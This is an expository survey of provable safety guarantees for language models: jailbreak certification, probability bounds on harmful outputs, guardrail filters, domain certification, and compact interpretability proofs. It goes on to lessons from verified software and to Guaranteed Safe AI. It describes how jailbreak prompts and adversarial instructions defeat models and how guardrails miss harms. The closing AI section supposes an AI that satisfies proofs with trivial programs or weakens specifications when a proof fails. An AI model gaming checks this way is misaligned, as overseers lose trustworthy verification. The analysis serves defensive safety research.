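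*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts randomized smoothing to prompts by hiding randomly chosen parts of the user's text instead of adding noise to pixels. In an invented example of such a guarantee, the software makes many copies of a 100-word prompt, each showing only 10 words, and refuses the prompt if the model refuses most of the copies. If an attacker replaces three words, about 73% of the copies contain none of them, so at most 27% of the votes can change. A prompt that the model refuses in 78% of copies therefore remains refused. If the attacker replaces seven words, 53% of the votes can change, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee.

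Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the success rate of one class of attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. Their certificate, like a perturbation bound on an image, guarantees only stability under small changes, so their description of the result as a "deterministic certificate of safety" goes too far.

### Bounds for a single prompt

Nazeri and colleagues fix one prompt and bound the probability p that the model gives a harmful answer to it. They rely on an oracle, which is a program or person that labels any text harmful or harmless. If the beginning of an answer counts as harmful, so does every continuation of it.

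The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If one token has probability 0.01 of coming first and another then has probability 0.02 of coming second, an answer begins with that pair with probability 0.0002. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful beginnings and add up their probabilities without counting any answer twice. The total can't exceed p, the probability of a harmful answer, because the search may miss harmful answers but counts no harmless ones. This lower bound holds with certainty, unlike an estimate from samples.

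In one experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search found a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of a harmful answer after generating 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens produced no harmful answers, which gave a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 5.2% with 95% confidence. The two bounds differ by a factor of more than 100,000. For the Phi-4 model with a different prompt, the lower bound was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the upper bound was 26%.

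A lower bound on p can refute a safety claim but can't establish one. The first result, for example, would disprove a developer's claim that p is below one in a billion for the Llama prompt. The Phi-4 result refutes almost nothing that a developer would want to claim. Nazeri and colleagues write that the model can't be certified for safety because they found harmful answers, but this follows only if safety means that p is exactly zero. Hardly any language model could meet that standard, since the network itself gives every token a probability above zero.

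"Harmful" also means whatever the oracle labels harmful. In three of the experiments, the oracle labeled an answer harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. The terms in one experiment were software tools for computer networks. An answer that warned the user about breaking the law and then mentioned a common networking package therefore counted as harmful, but one that gave real help without naming any of the three tools would not have.

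To get an upper bound that holds with certainty, a verifier has to account for the answers it hasn't examined. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this by always extending the most probable unfinished answer. Suppose that finished answers with a total probability of 0.85 pass the oracle, finished answers totaling 0.03 fail it, and unfinished answers make up the other 0.12. The probability of a failing answer is then between 0.03 and 0.15. These bounds are correct whenever the program stops, and they get tighter the longer it runs.

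Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task. They call a prompt "risky" if the model gives a failing answer with probability above 10%, and "safe" otherwise. They could not classify some prompts because the bounds on this probability were too loose.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
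| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The prompts combine test requests with adversarial instructions, so the counts don't describe everyday use. The standard for "safe" is also very low, since a prompt can count as safe even if the model gives a toxic answer one time in ten. To show that the probability of a toxic answer is below one in a million, the program would have to leave less than a millionth of the total probability unresolved. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, it left an average of 22% unresolved.

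The answers had at most 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words. The program treats a longer answer as complete when it reaches that limit, so the bounds don't cover anything the model would write afterwards. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible answers grows very quickly with length. They assume that the software uses the model's raw probabilities, so other settings require a new calculation.

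The oracle for a third task, privacy, is closer to an actual requirement. An answer fails if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from a leaked collection. People can agree on whether an answer contains one of these addresses, while they often can't agree on whether an answer is toxic. However, the oracle ignores every other kind of private information.

Wadhwa and colleagues used the same method to show that a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, can give an unsafe answer after a safe-looking chain. This matters because people often judge such a model by reading its chain. They looked at chains in which the model had drafted code that passed the security check. After 22% of these chains for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of containing insecure code. The test used only ten prompts per task, but that is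 enough to show that this can happen.

### Bounds for a distribution of prompts

A developer usually wants to know how a model behaves across many prompts. Lumos is a programming language for this purpose. The developer writes a short program that generates random prompts, and Lumos runs the model on a sample of them. It then calculates a confidence interval for the probability of an acceptable answer, often with the Clopper–Pearson method.

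Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test two models that answer questions about images. The images were scenes from a driving simulator, and the questions included whether a right turn was possible and whether the car needed to stop. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the share of correct answers, each based on 200 scenes.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
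| Right turn | Llava | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Right turn | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Braking | Llava | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Braking | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Chaudhary and colleagues call Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in the rain a critical safety failure. But a right turn was possible in every scene, so every wrong answer was a failure to say so. In the example they print, the model advised against turning because visibility was poor. A car that needlessly declines a turn is usually in less danger than one that turns into an obstacle. The braking scores don't distinguish between missing a barrier and calling for a stop on a clear road.

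Chaudhary and colleagues also combined Lumos with BEAVER to bound the probability that a model does not reveal a private email address. Averaged over ten distributions of adversarial prompts, the interval was 39% to 90% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 52% to 76% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The intervals are wide because each is based on only 50 prompts and BEAVER left some answers unresolved.

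When Chaudhary and colleagues instead took one answer per prompt with the models' default settings, the interval was 94% to 99% for both models. These intervals don't overlap with the first ones, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute it to the settings, since BEAVER counts every answer the model could give, including ones that the default settings make less likely. A developer who certifies a model under its default settings therefore learns little about how it will behave if a user changes them.

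A favourable result supports a safety claim only if prompts in use follow the distribution in the developer's program. Attackers have no reason to follow it. An unfavourable result can refute a safety claim without such a match. Wadhwa and colleagues report, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky for every model they tested. An attacker can pick one of those prompts, so the result refutes a claim of privacy even if ordinary users never write anything similar.

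*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) adds a filter to a language model and bounds the risk that remains. A second model, called a guardrail, scores the answer as the language model writes it, and the software replaces any sentence or similar unit that scores as unsafe. Kang and colleagues then run the whole system on calibration prompts. The guardrail gives each answer a risk between 0 and 1, and they use the average to calculate an upper bound on the risk. With 1,000 calibration prompts and an average risk of zero, the bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence, the same as the 3/n rule gives. If the average risk is 5%, the bound is just under 7%.

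The paper states this result as a bound on the risk of an answer to a given prompt, but the proof bounds only the average risk over prompts. As with conformal prediction, the risk for some kinds of prompt may be much higher than that average.

The larger weakness is that the same guardrail filters and scores the answers. If it fails to recognise a kind of harm, answers with that harm pass the filter and get low risk scores. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on a reliable classifier and that unfamiliar prompts or new attacks may make the system unsafe. They tested the certificate on two standard collections of harmful requests, and the measured risk always stayed below the chosen limit of 10%. These results support the statistics but can't reveal harm that the guardrail misses.

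Another theorem shows that the filter leaves the relative probabilities of acceptable answers unchanged. It assumes that an answer with one unsafe part is unsafe as a whole. This assumption is sensible for instructions for committing a crime, but not for an answer that quotes a dangerous medical myth and then explains why it is false.

### A bound for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented. Their method, VALID, keeps a chatbot on its intended topic. It uses a capable language model L and a smaller guide model G, which they train only on text about that topic. VALID works as follows:

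1. L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The software compares L(y|x), the probability that L gives this answer to this prompt, with G(y), the probability that the guide produces the same text without seeing any prompt.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), the user receives the answer. The developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise L tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

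Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system gives the answer y. Then for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y).

The proof has two cases. If L(y|x) is above the limit in step 3, the system never outputs y. Otherwise, each attempt produces y with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y), and there are at most T attempts. The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the bound because the guide never receives it, so an attacker can't raise the bound by changing the prompt.

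With k = 4, a 20-token answer, one attempt, and G(y) = 2⁻²⁰⁰, the system gives this answer with probability at most 2⁸⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹²⁰, which is less than one in 10³⁶. But the bound applies to one exact sequence of tokens. If 2¹²⁰ forbidden answers each have this bound, their bounds add up to 1, and the theorem does not rule out the system giving a forbidden answer every time.

Most sequences of 20 tokens are gibberish, so the number of meaningful forbidden answers may be far smaller than 2¹²⁰, but nobody knows how many there are. We can also add up G(y) over all the forbidden answers. To keep the total probability of a forbidden 20-token answer below about one in a million, this sum would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is too small to confirm by sampling from the guide.

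Emde and colleagues recognise that nobody can list the forbidden set, so they report the largest bound for any single response in a finite collection of off-topic responses. They suggest that a service with ten requests a second could limit off-topic responses from such a collection to about one a year by keeping this bound near 10⁻⁹. That is true for any one response, but if the collection contained 1,000 responses, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the service could give one of them about 300 times a year.

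In the experiments, when k was set to reject 10% of on-topic texts, at least 95% of off-topic texts had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰. A medical version used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a test of medical questions. When Emde and colleagues also required the system to accept the correct answer, the score fell to 66.7% with the limit at 10⁻⁵ and to 47.7% with the limit at 10⁻¹⁰.

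VALID restricts the topic but doesn't check whether an answer is good. Emde and colleagues point out that "Once a year" is a reasonable answer about tax reports, but a tax chatbot might also give it to someone who asks how often to shower. They also say that the guide often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. A medical chatbot that recommends ten times the right dose is still on topic, so the guarantee doesn't protect a patient from that mistake. The guarantee is more useful to a hospital that doesn't want its chatbot to help with tax fraud.

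### Proofs based on how the model works

The guarantees so far treat the model mostly as a black box. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a network computes its outputs, and a good explanation can make a proof much shorter. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes using explanations in proofs, a method called compact proofs, as a way to test the explanations. A program uses the explanation to calculate a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy, and a better explanation tightens the bound or reduces the computation needed.

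In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove how accurate 151 small transformers are. Transformers are the type of network used in language models. Each of these has about 8,300 parameters and is trained to take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only about 17 million (64⁴) possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them.

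To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues first worked out how the models operate. A transformer's attention mechanism determines how much weight each part of the input gets. In these models, a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight, and the model copies it to the output.

This structure reduces the number of cases to check, because each simple input helps prove that the model is right on many others. For example, to prove that a model gets the input (10, 25, 40, 7) right, it is enough to check simpler inputs made from the same numbers, such as (10, 10, 40, 7) and (25, 25, 40, 7). The original input is a kind of mixture of these, and if the model picks 40 for all of them, it also picks 40 for the mixture. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

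| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check the simpler inputs | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also approximate parts of the network | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Even shorter proofs lose much more accuracy, because they replace parts of the model with approximations and must hold even if the errors combine in the worst possible way. In some versions the proved accuracy is almost zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up, which would limit the method on large models.

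*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend Gross and colleagues' approach to TinyStories, a language model of 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. Gross and colleagues had to write each proof strategy by hand. The newer paper trains a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activity in all the model's layers as a combination of a few features, and shows how to turn any crosscoder into a proof. The error after each layer is at most K times the previous error, plus a new error from that layer, where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. If K is 2 in every layer, ten layers can multiply an early error by up to 1,024.

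The paper obtains useful bounds for individual layers but not yet for the whole model. Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same neuron. Adding a penalty in training raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 80%, but made the crosscoder's description of the model about 20% less accurate. Training with this penalty may eventually make whole-model proofs possible.

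Even then, the proof would show that the model predicts the next token well on a given set of texts. A safety claim depends on a different property, and to prove it researchers would first have to define harmful text mathematically. Nobody has such a definition, whereas "the largest of four numbers" can be defined in one line.

### Proofs about the software around the model

Developers don't have to define harmful text if they only need to restrict what a model can do. An agent is a language model whose outputs trigger actions, such as sending emails or deleting files. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) proposes that the model should only suggest actions, while a small program decides whether to carry them out. The paper uses Lean, a proof assistant, to prove properties of this program.

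Suppose a hospital's program sends an email only if the recipient is on an approved list. A proof can show that the program follows this rule for every message a language model might suggest, so the guarantee holds for any prompt and any model, even one an attacker controls. The third premise is automatically true because the set X contains every possible text. The hospital still has to ensure that the list is right and that the model has no other way to send data.

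This resembles the run-time monitors that keep a car from hitting an obstacle, and it depends just as much on good rules. Koomullil tested a checker for file operations on a set of unsafe actions. It blocked 67% of them, short of the 95% target, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 28%. The checker blocked no legitimate deletions. The proofs were correct, but Koomullil's written conditions didn't cover the unsafe actions it missed. A developer could still use the program's records to find the missing conditions and add them.

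Koomullil tries to prove that an output meets a stated specification, not that it is correct about the world. For answers based on retrieved documents, one certificate proves that the software blocks an answer if too much of it contradicts the documents, but the software relies on a separate language tool to detect contradictions. In a test on public data, the system caught every contradiction Koomullil had inserted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of good answers. If the documents are false, an answer that agrees with them still passes.

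A proof can establish that the hospital's patient records never go to an address outside the approved list. The proof would still be valid if a doctor on that list received an email with a false diagnosis, whether the model made a mistake or was trained to deceive.

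## What verified software shows about proofs and failures

The program that decides which of a hospital's emails go out is ordinary software. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have been proving that ordinary programs meet their specifications, a practice called program verification. Critics have long argued that such a proof can't establish how a physical machine will behave. Researchers have since tested and attacked many verified programs, so we can compare the critics' arguments with what went wrong.

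### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that a mathematical proof earns trust because mathematicians read it, retell it, generalise it and use it. Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and eleven years passed before Heawood found the fatal flaw. They argued that proofs about programs never get such readers, because each proof is long, dull and about a single program. They also thought automatic tools wouldn't help. In their view, a programmer who fed a real-life program into a verifier would always get the answer "NOT VERIFIED", because every complex thing that people make is imperfect.

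The examples below show that this prediction was wrong. The lack of readers also matters less than it seemed in 1979, because a small program can check every step of a proof that no person would finish reading. Lipton (2019) reports in *A Polemical Overreach?* that people still called the paper a polemical overreach forty years later.

Two other objections in De Millo and colleagues' paper have held up better. The first is the specification gap. Requirements are informal and programs are formal, so the step from one to the other has to be informal. The second is that a proof is worth something only if people derive the program and its specification independently, and in practice programmers adjust either one until the two match. One of the letters in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, which the same journal printed in November 1979, distinguishes bugs in a program from errors in its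 specification. A proof can rule out the bugs even if it does nothing about the specification errors.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals, which the system's designers had not foreseen. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm.

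Smith argues that a model always stands between a program and the world. The designers of the warning system had a model of what reflects radar, and it left out the moon. Both the program and its specification use the terms of the model, so a proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" instead of correctness.

Even within the model, the specification can differ from what people meant. In Smith's example, a program must factor a number C into A and B, and the specification is that A × B = C. Given 14, the program can return 1 and 14 and still meet the specification. If we add that neither A nor B may be 1, it can return −1 and −14.

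Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program Verification* that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". He reasoned that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer causes physical events, which we can learn about only from experience.

The replies were angry. Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and wrote that nobody in the field had promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had done so in 1969, when he wrote that we can in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Barwise (1989) also quoted Hoare's sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and a reader pointed out that Barwise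 had left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words didn't settle the matter, because "environment" could mean either the real surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

Fetzer's conclusion is true, but it applies equally to bridges. Nobody can prove that a physical bridge will stand, yet engineers still calculate loads. Barwise makes this point by treating program verification as applied mathematics, which is as good as the fit between a model and what it describes. Barwise thought the fit was better than usual for computers, because people designed them and know how they work. The fit is much worse for a computer's surroundings and users. If so, verified software should rarely fail inside the part that the proof covers, and should fail more often where that part meets anything else.

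### Testing verified programs

A compiler translates human-readable code into machine instructions. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) described Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and mistranslated others without warning.

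One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved most of its translation correct. Csmith found two kinds of problem in it besides a handful of crashes:

- Six bugs made CompCert produce wrong code without a warning. All six were in the front end, the part that first reads the program, which the proof didn't cover. In one case CompCert's output gave 0 for a comparison whose right answer is 1.
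- Two bugs produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The formal model of the PowerPC processor left out the limit, because the developers expected the next tool in the chain to catch such numbers. It did.

Csmith found no bugs in the proved optimisations. In GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, 49 of the 79 reported bugs were in the corresponding part, and in LLVM, 75 of 202 were. The main developer of CompCert then extended the proof to some of the code where the first six bugs had been. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so these results don't cover those features.

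Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data, which must stay consistent even if some computers crash or messages are lost. The rules for this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues read the prototypes' code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs. In the table, "shim" means the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.

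| System | Bugs in the shim | Bugs in verification tools | Bugs in specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 |

A search lasting more than eight months found no bug in any of the verified protocols, whereas mature systems without proofs have many. IronFleet had the least unverified code of the systems studied, and the search found no bugs in its shim.

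Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the environment the software ran in. Verdi's server was written for requests that arrive in one piece, and it crashed when it received only part of one. Chapar's servers were written for a network that never delivers a message twice, so a repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data. Verdi also deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

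One of Verdi's bugs is an exception, because the crash happened in code generated from the verified part. If a computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a recursive function ran out of memory. The logic was correct, but the proof didn't cover memory use.

The specification bugs caused no failures at the time, but they would have let a faulty program pass verification. IronFleet's program carried out each request only once, even if it arrived twice, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned off the safeguard by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and didn't read the standard definition as requiring the safeguard. Either way, someone who relied on the word "verified" could have expected a guarantee that the proof didn't provide. In Chapar,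 a check in a photo-sharing example tested a condition that was always true at that point, so it could never fail.

Sixteen bugs in three prototypes are too few to estimate how often verified systems fail. They are better evidence of where to look for bugs, especially since the interfaces and specifications that contained them made up only a few hundred lines.

### A kernel and its assumptions

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. seL4 is a small kernel with a proof that its C code meets its specification. According to Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, the proof covers 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, including a good deal of new research.

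seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes for granted that the hardware works, that several hundred lines of assembly code are right, and that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the machine in a proper state. It also requires that no other device, such as a network card, overwrites the kernel's memory. For the proof that secrets don't leak, the developers add an assumption that they know to be false, namely that their model includes every channel through which information can travel. The theorem therefore covers only the channels in the model, and a program might still learn something by timing how long an operation takes. The same page advises anyone who worries about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead.

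The list of assumptions behind seL4's proof is useful even though it isn't reassuring. Someone attacking or inspecting an ordinary kernel has to consider all of its code, but with seL4 they can start with this list, which fits on a page.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had attackers test software of this kind in its HACMS programme, which began in 2012. At first, they could easily take over the programme's small drone. Engineers then rebuilt its software with verified components, and the attackers failed to take control in six weeks, although they had the source code. In a later test on Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, the attackers started with control of one compartment of a computer that ran seL4. They could crash that compartment but couldn't get out of it to disturb the flight. The engineers had also used safer programming languages and simpler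 designs, so the proofs were only part of the reason the attacks failed.

Attackers did better against WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks. A laptop and an access point begin by exchanging four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who the two parties are. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke the encryption anyway, with an attack called KRACK:

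1. The laptop installs the key when it receives the third message, and sends a reply.
2. The attacker blocks the reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The laptop installs the same key a second time. This resets a counter that is supposed to make the encryption of every packet different.
4. The laptop now encrypts new packets in the same way as old ones, and the attacker can work out what some of them contain.

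Both proved properties remained true throughout, since the attacker never learns the key. The proof's model didn't include the installation of the key.

### Where the faults went

Barwise's expectation holds up well. Faults became rare or vanished in the parts the proofs covered, but remained in unverified code, models of the surroundings and specifications. A careful proof of a program makes the first of the five premises very likely to hold, usually more so than for neural networks, whose verifiers still give wrong answers in competition. Most of the bugs in CompCert and the distributed systems concern the second premise, that the running system does what the verified object does, or the third, that its inputs are the expected ones. In KRACK and IronFleet, the proved property was weaker than the one people needed.

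Compilers and protocols also suit proof unusually well. A compiler is correct if its output does what the original program would do, and both programs are formal objects. A pedestrian detector has no comparable formal object to be checked against, so the evidence from CompCert supports relying on proofs about a car's braking program much more than on proofs about its vision.

### When AI writes the proofs

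Until recently, most software went unverified because proofs were too expensive. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) describes considerable disagreement about whether verification is practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. The expense of proofs is now falling. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Lance Fortnow, October 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lean checked the proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. De Millo and colleagues had thought fully automatic verification "out of the question", partly because formal proofs even of mathematical theorems can be immensely long.

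Experts can easily agree on what a proof or refutation of a famous conjecture has to show, because the conjecture's statement is short. Specifications of real software, however, can be as long as the software, and people keep changing them. De Millo and colleagues mention the French railways' payroll, which had more than 3,000 rates of pay, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill.

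If proofs took less work to write, engineers could verify the start-up code, the front end and the shim instead of leaving them out, which should remove many of the faults described above. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that verified communication code would have prevented about half of the shim bugs. But the new proofs would need a model of the network in which messages can arrive twice, in pieces or not at all, and a proof based on a wrong model would miss the same bugs again.

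Proofs that take less work to write would also help with a problem described in Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* (2026). The Raft protocol has a formal specification, yet programs based on it still contain bugs, whether people or language models write them. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the explanation is plausible: a proof about the design doesn't cover code later written from it. Verdi shows that a proof can also cover Raft's code, and AI could make such proofs routine. They would not solve the other problem Antithesis raises, that formal specifications are rarely complete.

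AI could make incomplete specifications more dangerous. A human programmer asked to factor 14 knows what factoring is for and will rarely return 1 and 14, even if the task is badly worded. An AI system that searches for any program with a valid proof may well find a trivial one first. For example, a program that never sends email satisfies the hospital's rule against emailing unapproved addresses.

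The objection about independence also becomes more serious if one model writes the specification, the program and the proof. A single misunderstanding can end up in both the specification and the program, and the proof will then succeed because they agree. The model may also weaken the specification whenever a proof fails, as programmers sometimes do. A proof checker can't detect either problem, since the proof is valid in both cases.

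However, when proofs are easier to produce, specifications are also easier to test. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification probably doesn't require what the disabled parts did. Engineers could also have two teams write specifications separately, then ask an AI system to prove them equivalent or find a case where they differ. A person would still have to decide which specification is right, but a specific disagreement is much easier to judge than hundreds of lines of logic.

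These checks work best on requirements that someone can state once they see an example, such as "not 1 and 14". They are less useful for finding mistakes in assumptions about the world. In 1960, two teams that both forgot the moon would have written matching specifications, and disabling parts of the program would not have revealed the omission. As proofs take less work, errors in verified software will probably come mainly from specifications and assumptions, unless engineers put much of the saved effort into examining them.

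## Guaranteed safe AI: the argument, the objections and the replies

If errors in verified software come mainly from specifications and assumptions, making advanced AI safe by proof requires getting those right too. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that people could safely use AI they don't trust if each of its actions had to come with a proof of safety. This would include artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem, and that a small program can check any proof it offers with little computation.

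Tegmark and Omohundro propose building proof checks into hardware. A graphics chip would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the chip's specification, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect neural networks to discover algorithms and proofs, but they think the powerful systems people deploy will mostly be ordinary programs, because neural networks are too messy to verify. They call this approach the only path to AGI with guaranteed control.

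Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, widened the proposal into a family of approaches with three components:

- A world model predicts what the AI system's outputs will cause.
- A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification, according to the world model.

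In Jackson and Zave's scheme, the world model corresponds to W, the assumptions about the world. The safety specification, despite its name, corresponds to the requirement R.

Suppose an AI system sets the gates of a dam to generate as much electricity as possible (all the figures for the dam are invented). The world model predicts the water level from the rainfall and the gate settings. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10 metres. A program called a gatekeeper stands between the AI system and the gates, and carries out a plan only if the verifier has shown that the plan satisfies the specification in every case the model allows.

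Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgement of a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
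| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for a few simple properties | Randomly varied tests |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks that recognise human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
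| 6 | | Handwritten and comprehensive | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

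They write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

The argument for safety then has four premises:

1. Whatever really happens is among the things the world model allows.
2. Nothing that satisfies the specification is an unacceptable harm.
3. The verifier is right that the system satisfies the specification in the model.
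4. The system affects the world only through outputs that the gatekeeper has checked.

If all four are true, the system causes no unacceptable harm. If the verifier proves only a probability, the conclusion holds with that probability. Supporters also claim that less demanding methods can't provide enough confidence, and their case for serious investment in the approach depends on this claim.

### World models that allow for uncertainty

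Andrew Dickson objects that any such proof will concern only a simplified, approximate and uncertain model of the world. To apply the model, engineers would also need detailed data about the state of the world at the start. Dickson's example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain kinds of bugs, but they had proved nothing about the landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

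Some safety proofs would also require scientific knowledge we don't yet have. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown, and that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, quotes and answers Dickson in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). A model need not be exact to be true. A prediction that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Ammann wants models that are "sound overapproximations", which allow everything that can happen and usually more. Such a model needs only a range for the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier would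 have to cover all of them.

This answers Dickson's objection in principle. The crosswind proof described earlier already works like this, since it assumes a limit on the wind's changes instead of predicting them. But we can prove less with a model that allows more possibilities.

At the dam, fully open gates lower the water by 1 metre an hour. If the rivers never raise it by more than 0.8 metres an hour, it is easy to prove that the gates can always keep up. Engineers who can't rule out a worse storm might raise the model's limit to 1.5 metres an hour. The water could then rise by half a metre an hour even with the gates fully open, so no controller could be proved safe. A model that allows any amount of rain is certain to be true, but it can't be used to prove any controller safe.

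The engineers can make the proof work by assuming that such rain lasts at most six hours in any seven days. The system must then keep the level at 7 metres or below in normal weather, which means generating considerably less electricity. The proof also now depends on the six-hour limit, and the only evidence for that limit is weather records.

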